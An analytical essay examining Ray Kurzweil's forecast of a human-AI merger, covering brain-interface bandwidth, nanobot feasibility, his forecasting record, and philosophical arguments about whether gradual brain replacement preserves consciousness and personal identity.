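Even an excellent implant might not make a person communicate much faster. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimate that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits of information a second. An expert typist, for example, types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit. Zheng and Meister got similar results for speech, video games and competitive puzzle-solving. The senses, by contrast, take in roughly a billion bits a second.

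At 10 bits a second, everything a person does in a 16-hour day comes to 72 kilobytes. Zheng and Meister suggest that Musk could just as well use a telephone as an implant. If the slow step is deciding what to do, a faster implant would be idle most of the time.

Progress in cursor control fits their estimate so far. In 2017 three people with an earlier implant reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits a second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. In 2024 Musk predicted that Neuralink would eventually beat the record by orders of magnitude. Its participants have since matched people who use a mouse, but the published scores remain close to 10 bits a second.

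Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in 2025 that the estimate leaves out most of what the brain does. A typist's brain also keeps the body upright and coordinates dozens of muscles, and counting letters doesn't measure that work. Paradromics' tests on sheep also suggest that a small patch of cortex carries far more than 10 bits a second.

This measure is more relevant for Kurzweil's purposes. His virtual neurons would exchange signals with the cortex before the person had decided anything, so a limit on deliberate choices would not directly limit those signals. But Zheng and Meister argue that people can follow only about one train of thought at a time. A larger cortex might remove that limit if it lies within the cortex, but nobody knows whether it does. If it lies elsewhere in the brain, millions of extra neurons could all be working on problems while the person remained aware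 of only one result at a time.

### Robots in the capillaries

Kurzweil is counting on robots in the capillaries rather than surgeons inserting millions of wires. In 2001 he was already forecasting that "nanobots" the size of blood cells would be viable by about 2030 and that billions of them would scan a brain from inside. He wrote that only their size and cost were not yet practical.

In 2001 the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley objected to a related idea, machines that build things atom by atom. He argued that the machine's "fingers" would also be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit around the atom they were placing. They would also be sticky, because atoms bond to whatever is near them. The engineer Eric Drexler answered that living cells assemble proteins precisely without any fingers. Smalley replied that cells do this in water with a limited range of materials,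 so their method wouldn't help to make a computer.

Smalley's objection doesn't rule out a nanobot in a capillary, since manufacturers could build one by another method. But Kurzweil's forecast requires billions of them per person, each with sensors, a power source and a transmitter, and he has not shown how a factory would make them.

The smallest working devices are still much too big to travel through the narrowest capillaries, where even a red blood cell, about 8 micrometres across, has to squeeze through. In 2025 researchers at Cornell University described a wireless implant that recorded brain activity in mice for a year. It was smaller than a grain of salt, at about 300 micrometres long and 70 wide. It also stayed where it was implanted and did not move through the bloodstream.

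Subsense, which Kurzweil now advises, is trying something simpler. Oreskovic (2026), in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, explains that people would inhale nanoparticles through the nose, and a cap containing magnetic coils would then use the particles to read or stimulate neurons. The particles are not robots, because the cap controls them. Subsense has raised $27 million and is experimenting on mice. The cap it showed in September was a non-working mock-up. Human trials of this method would have to begin very soon for the 2030s to be realistic.

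Nanobots would also have to communicate with the cloud quickly. Paradromics reports a total delay of 56 milliseconds when its system runs at more than 200 bits a second, and 11 milliseconds at a little over 100. Waiting longer gives the software more brain activity to work with, so a higher bit rate comes with a slower response. Sending data to a distant data centre and back would add to the delay. In a conversation, where people typically leave a fifth of a second between turns, nobody would notice an extra 10 milliseconds. But a group of virtual neurons that had to respond within 2 milliseconds could be no more than 200 kilometres away.

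### How Kurzweil's earlier dates turned out

Kurzweil often cites his record as a forecaster. In 2010 he reviewed 147 predictions he had made for 2009 and judged 127 of them, or 86 per cent, correct or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who studies AI forecasts, asked volunteers to score the 2009 predictions independently, and they accepted only about half. When he repeated the exercise with the predictions for 2019, the volunteers rated more than half plainly false.

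Scores like these depend on how generously a judge reads a vague sentence. Predictions with numbers are easier to check:

| Prediction from 2001 or 2006 | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A supercomputer performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, Kurzweil's estimate for a human brain | 2010 | One passed this in 2013 |
| $1,000 buys the same power | About 2023 | A $999 graphics card in 2025 had at most a tenth of it |
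| Computers read and understand documents | 2011–2020 | Language models could do this well by the early 2020s |
| Scientists know how the brain's several hundred regions work | About 2026 | Not achieved |
| Complete maps of a human brain's neurons and connections are possible | 2021–2030 | The largest detailed map of a mammal's brain covers a cubic millimetre |

The graphics card's figure counts very low-precision arithmetic, so the card would do worse in a stricter comparison. But the estimates in Kurzweil's 2006 essay for simulating the brain's functions go as low as 10¹⁴ calculations a second, which the card easily exceeds.

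His computing dates were therefore close or a few years too early, and his date of 2029 for human-level AI, which seemed eccentric in 1999, now looks reasonable. His biological dates, such as those for understanding and mapping the brain, have been much less accurate. Kurzweil also expects "longevity escape velocity" by 2029, when medicine would add at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. Life expectancy in the United States rose from 76.8 years in 2000 to 79.0 in 2024, about a month a year.

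He has also been wrong about the economy. FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) checks his 2001 claim that the American economy could safely grow by more than 3.5 per cent a year. Between 2002 and 2024 it grew that fast only in 2004 and in 2021, when it was recovering from the pandemic. Kurzweil answers that official figures ignore most of the value of free digital services. His reply has some merit, but it makes his claim about growth much harder to test.

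The difference between Kurzweil's AI and biology dates matters because a brain interface needs progress in both fields, so his record on AI is a poor reason to trust his date for the merger. AI developers can run thousands of experiments in a day and discard the failures, but testing whether an implant still works after ten years takes ten years, and a failed implant can harm the patient. Kurzweil expects advanced AI to speed up medicine by simulating experiments, and it may well shorten the search for new materials and designs. But a simulation of how living brain tissue will react to a new device is only as good as our knowledge of the brain, which is still limited.

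### Merging without an implant

Some people use "merging" to mean something that needs no interface. The neuroscientist Miguel Nicolelis, a pioneer of brain-machine interfaces, called the Singularity "a bunch of hot air" in Genetic Literacy Project's *The brain is not computable* (2013), but he expected people to assimilate machines more and more. Altman has suggested that a merger might begin with people becoming close friends with a chatbot.

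The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers defended this weaker idea in 1998. They imagined Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes what he needs to know in a notebook. He always carries it and trusts what he reads there, much as other people trust their memories. Clark and Chalmers concluded that the notebook is part of his mind. If they are right, a phone or a chatbot could be part of someone's mind too, and the speed of the link would matter less than how much the person relied on the tool.

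This may be a sensible way to use the word "mind", but it doesn't make Kurzweil's forecast any more likely. Otto has to look things up, and he can misread his own handwriting. He can use what is in the notebook, but he can't think any faster or hold a more complicated idea in his head. In the same way, people can come to rely on AI almost totally without the shared thinking that Kurzweil describes.

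Émile Torres, a philosopher and critic of Silicon Valley's plans for the future, thinks everyday reliance is dangerous because it gets people used to the larger project of merging. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, quotes Altman's 2017 argument that people must either merge with machines or fade into "an evolutionary tree branch". The most extreme version of Altman's merge involves uploading minds to the cloud. Torres asks who would own the computers running those minds, and predicts that billionaires would keep everyone else out. Uploaded people would have no bodies and could share memories so easily that the boundaries between individuals would dissolve. Torres would class them as a new species, "digital posthumans".

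Torres is right that the word covers very different things, and that a friendly chatbot can make the most radical of them sound familiar. But one doesn't necessarily lead to another. People have relied on writing for thousands of years without coming to want anything more radical, and uploading would need brain emulation, which talking to chatbots doesn't bring closer. The rich also may not keep the technology to themselves, since Subsense hopes to sell its device to ordinary consumers. The question about ownership is harder to dismiss, and it applies even without uploading. Otto owned his notebook, but someone who keeps much of their memory in a chatbot depends on a company that can change it, charge more for it or switch it off.

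## Replacing a brain piece by piece: would the person survive?

In *This is your brain on neural implants* (2012), an extract from his book *How to Create a Mind*, Kurzweil expects people to replace and extend parts of their brains "until ultimately most of our thinking will be in the cloud". This is only worth doing if the person who starts the process is still there at the end. Kurzweil thinks they would be, because he regards a person as a pattern that can pass from one material to another, much as a river keeps its shape while the water flows through. He calls this view "patternism".

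### You 2 and the patient who never left

Kurzweil tests patternism with two imagined procedures. In one, a team scans your brain while you sleep and builds a machine, "You 2", with all your memories and habits. You 2 wakes up convinced that it is you and delighted with its new body. The team then offers to dispose of your old body. You would refuse, and Kurzweil concludes that You 2 is conscious but is somebody else.

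In the other procedure, surgeons replace a small part of your brain with a device that does the same job. You still feel like yourself, so you go back for more operations until no living part of your brain is left. There is never a second person who claims to be you, and Kurzweil concludes that you have survived.

Kurzweil admits that you still end up as the same kind of machine as You 2, and he has given different answers to this puzzle. In the slides for a 2002 talk, *How Can We Possibly Tell If It's Conscious?*, he concluded that the fully replaced Ray is "not Ray but someone else", and asked when the change had happened. By 2012 he thought the patient survives. In his 2024 book he suggests that a person's consciousness "may somehow encompass all copies", which is hard to reconcile with his story about You 2, since you would feel nothing if somebody pinched the copy.

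In 2012 he was optimistic because bodies already replace themselves. He says that even long-lived neurons exchange their molecules within a month. This is partly wrong, because most neurons in the cortex date from around birth and keep most of their original DNA. Natural turnover also swaps each molecule for another of the same kind, inside a cell that stays alive. It shows that a person doesn't depend on particular atoms, but replacing living cells with silicon is a much bigger step.

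Our intuitions about copying a brain and replacing it gradually differ partly because the original person is still alive alongside the copy, while gradual replacement leaves only one person. The British philosopher Derek Parfit removed that difference in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined one surgeon who takes out a hundredth of a brain, inserts a replica of that part, and repeats this a hundred times. Another surgeon takes out all hundred parts before inserting all hundred replicas. Both patients end up with the same kind of brain, and each procedure leaves only one person. Parfit doubted that the order of the steps could determine whether the patient survived.

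Someone could reply that only the first patient's brain can keep working throughout, so only that patient can stay conscious. This reply assumes that the replacement parts support consciousness.

### A fan who sees pink and says red

David Chalmers, one of the two philosophers who imagined Otto, keeps these issues apart in *Mind Uploading* (2014). He asks whether the resulting machine would be conscious, and then whether it would be the same person. His answer to the first question relies on an argument from *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995). Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a headache feels. The argument goes as follows:

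1. Suppose that consciousness requires neurons. A silicon copy of a brain would then feel nothing, even if every chip did exactly what the corresponding neuron does.
2. Surgeons replace the neurons of a fan at a basketball game one by one. Each chip responds to its inputs just as the neuron did, so the fan's behaviour never changes.
3. The fan is conscious at the start and, if the supposition is right, feels nothing at the end. Somewhere in between, his experience must either vanish suddenly or fade.
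4. If it vanished suddenly, a single neuron would make the difference between a vivid experience and none. No known fundamental law of nature contains a jump like that.
5. If it faded, a half-replaced fan would see bright red uniforms as pale pink and feel a throbbing headache as a twinge. Yet he would still say, and apparently believe, that the red was dazzling and the pain was awful.
6. A rational, attentive person could hardly be so wrong about all his own experiences. The supposition is therefore probably false, and the silicon copy would be conscious.

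Chalmers offers this argument as a reason to find the conclusion plausible, not as a proof. John Searle had already described a patient whose experience fades in this way. The patient is going blind and wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly report a red object. Chalmers answers that the patient's horrified belief that he is going blind would need some basis in his brain, and it has none because the remaining neurons are doing exactly what they did before. This is a good answer to Searle's story, but it doesn't rule out experience fading without the patient forming any new belief about it.

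The weak premise is in step 6. Ordinary people are usually right about whether they have a headache, but nobody has tested whether the same is true of a person whose brain is half silicon. Chalmers says that the fan has no mental disorder, since everything in his brain functions as before. According to Mogensen's *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), the philosopher Ned Block objects that the fan's introspection is failing completely. Calling the fan healthy because he functions normally assumes that functioning is all that matters, which is the point in dispute.

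Chalmers also imagines a switch that moves control back and forth between part of a person's brain and a silicon duplicate. If the material affected experience, an apple might flip between looking red and looking blue without the person noticing. Chalmers finds this absurd, but the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge* (2010) that introspection could easily miss a real change if the signals that reach the front of the brain stay exactly the same.

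Chalmers says there is no point in performing the experiment, because the person would certainly report no change. But he also says this report would be evidence that is hard to dispute. These claims conflict, because if the person is certain to report no change whether or not their experience changes, hearing the report should not alter our opinion about which happened.

Mogensen proposes an alternative to sudden loss and fading. If a conscious experience is a pattern of activity across much of a living brain, then once chips have replaced many of the neurons, it may be unclear whether the pattern still counts as brain activity, just as it can be unclear whether a man with thinning hair is bald. The statement "the fan has his original experience" would then become gradually less true, without the fan ever having a pale pink experience. On this view, there would sometimes be no definite answer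 to whether anyone was experiencing anything, which Chalmers and Searle both reject. Mogensen admits that his reply depends on a disputed claim about large-scale brain activity.

Even if the fading qualia argument works, it doesn't establish everything Kurzweil needs. Chalmers imagines chips that function exactly like the neurons they replace, while Kurzweil's patient comes out of the first operation with a better memory. From then on, the patient's brain is no longer a functional copy of the original, so the argument doesn't show whether the added parts would feel like anything, or what they would feel like.

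### Why the material might matter

Searle thought that brains cause consciousness as stomachs cause digestion. A computer simulation of a stomach can't digest a pizza, and he saw no reason why a simulated brain should be conscious. Chalmers replies that a simulated storm isn't wet, but a simulated computer really is a computer. Neither comparison settles whether consciousness is more like digestion or more like computing. Searle accepted that an artificial device could be conscious if it had the right causal powers, but he never identified those powers, so engineers can't test whether a device has them.

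The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory holds that a system is conscious to the extent that its parts affect one another as a whole. The theory's measure, Φ (phi), is roughly how much of this cause-and-effect structure would disappear if someone cut the system at its weakest point. Φ depends on how the physical parts interact, regardless of the program they are running. In an ordinary computer, each transistor affects only a few others, so the hardware divides into many small units with very little Φ. According to the theory, a conventional computer therefore wouldn't be conscious even if it simulated a human brain perfectly.

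Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who supports the theory, compares this to a simulated black hole, which doesn't suck anyone in. Science News' *‘Then I Am Myself the World’ ponders what it means to be conscious* also reports his point that one neuron can interact with thousands of others.

If the theory is right, the location of the replacement parts matters a great deal. Chips inside the skull with the same physical connections as neurons might preserve consciousness, but a cloud neocortex running on ordinary processors would add nothing to the person's conscious experience.

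The theory also includes a rule that when conscious systems would overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious. Koch has imagined engineers joining two people's brains with more and more artificial connections. At first there are two minds. Then one more connection raises the Φ of the whole above that of either brain, and a single new mind replaces both. Chalmers thought this kind of sudden change implausible, but here it follows from a general rule. If a person merged with a machine that had the right hardware, the original person's mind could end at the moment the link became good enough.

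There are serious doubts about the theory. In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed a letter calling it pseudoscience. Nobody can calculate Φ exactly for even a small brain, because there are too many ways to divide it in two. A system with n parts has 2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1 such divisions, or about 4 × 10⁹⁰ for the roundworm's 302 neurons.

Anil Seth connects consciousness with being alive. In his account, the brain's most basic task is to keep the body alive, which it does by constantly predicting and adjusting things like heart rate and blood chemistry. He describes emotions and the bare feeling of being alive as how this regulation feels from the inside, with other experiences building on them. The regulation extends down to the metabolism of single cells, whereas a chip has no metabolism to maintain.

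Seth also challenges the premise that a chip could replace a neuron. Some neurons may fire partly to clear away by-products of their own metabolism, so a chip would have to take that metabolism into account to fire at the same times. This makes replacement harder but doesn't rule it out, because a chip could perhaps calculate what the metabolism would have done. Seth's positive case for linking consciousness to life is suggestive, since every creature we know to be conscious is alive. But these creatures share many other features, and nobody knows which of them consciousness requires.

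### Faces, letters and 256 brains

In 2025 a group of laboratories called the Cogitate Consortium published in *Nature* a test of integrated information theory against a rival, global neuronal workspace theory. Workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised systems at once. Many of its supporters think a machine that did the same could be conscious. Supporters of both theories helped design the experiment and agreed in advance on what each theory predicted.

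The researchers recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects and letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. They used brain scanners, sensors that detect magnetic fields, and electrodes already implanted in the brains of epilepsy patients.

Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a picture was visible, but the researchers did not find this. Workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when the picture disappeared, but this was mostly missing. The front of the brain also carried less information about some features of the pictures than workspace theory predicted. Some of each theory's other predictions were correct.

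The experiment produced evidence against both theories but didn't settle which was right. Supporters of each could give up a claim about where or when something happens in the brain and keep the central idea. We also learn little about silicon from it, because every participant had a brain that broadcasts information, has a rich physical structure and is alive. The experiment therefore couldn't show which of these features a machine would need to be conscious.

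### One per cent a month

A machine could be conscious and still not be the person whose brain it replaced. Identical twins could have exactly the same kind of experiences, but if one died, he would not live on as his brother.

Chalmers sets out an argument for each side. In the argument against survival, a scan leaves the original, BioDave, unharmed and produces a conscious copy, DigiDave. BioDave presumably keeps Dave's house and friends, because he is Dave and DigiDave isn't. It would then be odd if killing BioDave could turn DigiDave into Dave. This suggests that a scan that destroys the brain kills the person.

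Suppose that surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month for 100 months. It's hard to believe that any one operation turns him into somebody else. If none does, the final system is still Dave. The surgeons could do the same work in hours, then minutes, then seconds, with no obvious point at which it becomes fatal. This suggests that even instant replacement might preserve the person.

Chalmers leans towards survival. He would accept gradual replacement but would hesitate before a scan that destroyed his brain. Other philosophers are divided. He cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 of them about a machine that destroys a person and rebuilds them from new matter; 38 per cent leaned towards survival and 31 per cent towards death. In a 2020 survey about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, about 54 per cent answered that the person would die and 27 per cent that they would survive.

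In *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons* (1987), Parfit argues that whether a person would survive sometimes has no answer. He imagines operations that replace anything from 1 to 100 per cent of a person's cells with exact duplicates. If the result must always be either the original person or someone else, there has to be a critical percentage, perhaps 49, beyond which replacing a few more cells would make the result someone else. Nobody could discover that percentage, because every patient would wake up believing that they had survived.

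Parfit thinks there is no percentage of replaced brain cells at which the original person ceases to exist. Once we know how many cells the surgeons replaced and that the patient's memories and character are intact, we know everything. Asking whether to call the patient the same person is then like asking whether a club that re-forms years later, with the same name and rules, is the same club. His reasoning depends on denying that a person is something separate from a brain, a body and a series of experiences. Someone who believes in souls will say there is a further fact about whether the patient survived, even if we can't discover it.

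He concludes that we should care about psychological links, such as memories, intentions and character traits, rather than identity. A replica could have those links too, so in his view being destroyed and replicated is about as good as surviving in the ordinary way. He accepts that this is hard to believe.

According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019), these links come in degrees, and so does survival as Parfit understands it. The notes distinguish connectedness, which depends on direct links between two stages of a life, from continuity, which needs only an unbroken chain of them. As an invented example, suppose a person keeps 95 per cent of these links from each year to the next. After 50 years the chain is unbroken, but only 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 per cent, of the original links remain. If a merger cut the yearly figure to 50 per cent, only about 3 per cent would remain after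 five years, a loss that would take about 68 years at the ordinary rate. The speed of a merger therefore matters if Parfit is right that connectedness matters more than continuity.

### A package called Merge

Susan Schneider uses patternism, the view that a person is a particular pattern, to argue against its own supporters. In 2019 she imagined a shop selling improvements to the mind. One package, called Merge, would gradually enhance customers' mental functions and move all of those functions to the cloud over five years. If patternism is right, she argues, a large enough change to the pattern will end the customer's existence.

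Patternists can answer that patterns change all the time, and that a child survives growing into an adult. They then need to say which changes a person can survive, and Kurzweil hasn't done so. His replacement story avoids the problem because the surgeons preserve every memory and connection, but his forecast doesn't, since the purpose of merging is to think in ways that the old pattern didn't allow.

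At first, a merger requires a weaker assumption than patternism, because the living brain stays in place. Someone with a small brain extension would have as good a claim to have survived as someone with a cochlear implant. But Kurzweil expects a millionfold increase. If the extension did a million times as much thinking as the brain, the brain's share would be about 0.0001 per cent. Most of what the person remembered and wanted might then depend on the machine, even though the surgeons had removed no neurons.

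Chalmers thinks a person could survive even a complete redesign if each stage were psychologically close to the one before. That is reasonable if continuity is enough for survival, but Schneider's warning is more persuasive if survival depends on staying fairly similar to the person who chose to merge. Neither has shown which is true, and Schneider's uncertainty is a good reason to go slowly.

### The saint and the axe murderer

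William Dembski argued against the idea that people are machines in *Are We Spiritual Machines?* (1999), an essay in the magazine First Things that he later adapted for the book of the same name. He defines a machine as a system completely determined by its physical parts. Swapping a part for an identical one makes no difference to such a system, so he concludes that "For a machine, all that it is is what it is at this moment."

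Dembski's most striking example is an axe murderer who has a stroke just before he dies. By chance, the stroke leaves his brain in the same state as Mother Teresa's at her most charitable. Dembski argues that if the murderer is only a machine, his crimes no longer matter. He thinks a person must have something more, a "substantial form" that keeps them the same individual over time.

This conclusion doesn't follow, because the history of a purely physical thing can matter. A perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery because of where it came from. But Dembski has found a weakness in the simplest form of patternism, on which only the present pattern counts and You 2 would therefore be you. Kurzweil denied that in 2012, so he must also require the pattern to have the right history. He hasn't explained why gradual operations provide the right history and a scan doesn't.

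Dembski objects on religious grounds that God could not make himself known to a machine. If God acted on a machine, he would introduce something non-physical, and by Dembski's definition the device would no longer be a machine. Dembski calls the spirituality of such a device "impoverished". Kurzweil replied in his 2005 book that this is a tautology, and he is right, because the definition rules out God's influence from the start. It also gives a believer no reason to think that God might act on a brain of neurons but not on one of silicon.

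Kurzweil added that if Dembski's extra-material stuff existed, he would like to know where to get some. In *The Primacy of the First Person*, Dembski answers that Kurzweil already has it, because it is the "I" that wants some. He says patterns need somebody to interpret them, as a book needs a reader, and Kurzweil offers only patterns that interpret other patterns. The reply is clever, but it doesn't explain how the reader inside the brain understands anything. Dembski's stronger argument is that patterns alone don't explain why anyone has a point of view. Kurzweil partly concedes this, since he thinks no objective test can detect another being's experience.

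### Switching the extension off

A merger that worked perfectly as engineering could therefore have three outcomes. The result might be a capable system that isn't conscious, a conscious being who is someone else, or the same person with a larger mind. The obvious test, asking, can't separate them:

| Observation | Capable but not conscious | Conscious but someone else | Same person enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|
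| It says "I'm conscious, and I'm still me" | Expected | Expected | Expected |
| It has the physical features that consciousness requires | No | Yes | Yes |
| It shares most of the original's memories and character | Possible | Possible | Expected |
| The original is alive elsewhere | Possible | Possible | No, unless one person can be in two places |

Chalmers, like Kurzweil, expects people to accept such machines as conscious. But friends and relatives would judge by behaviour, which could be the same in all three cases.

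The physical features would be a better guide if scientists knew what they were. To learn more, Schneider has proposed putting a chip in a part of the brain that supports experience and asking the patient what has changed. Some people with damage to the visual cortex can point to objects they insist they can't see, a condition called blindsight. Similarly, if a patient with an artificial visual cortex could name every colour but said everything was dark, the chip would seem to have supplied the ability to identify colours without the experience of seeing them.

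Even if the patient reported a change, the chip might have failed to copy some function of the neurons, and that failure, rather than the silicon, would be the cause. The better the copy, the less we could learn from the patient's report, and a perfect copy would guarantee that the patient noticed nothing. Kurzweil's examples of people who already have replacement parts don't help much either, because neither a cochlear implant nor an implant for Parkinson's disease, which sends pulses into living tissue, replaces a part of the brain that supports experience.

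Evidence about identity would be easier to collect. Psychologists could measure how much the augmented person's memories, values and plans had changed, and surgeons could record what they had replaced and when. If Parfit is right, there would be nothing more to find out about whether the person had survived, but if people have souls, this evidence would not show whether the same soul was still present.

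Merging has one practical advantage over replacement. While the living brain is intact, engineers can switch the extension off and ask the person whether the thoughts they had with it on felt like their own. The person's memory might be wrong, but the answer would come from a brain we have good reason to think is conscious. The test would stop being safe once the person depended on the extension to remember who they were.
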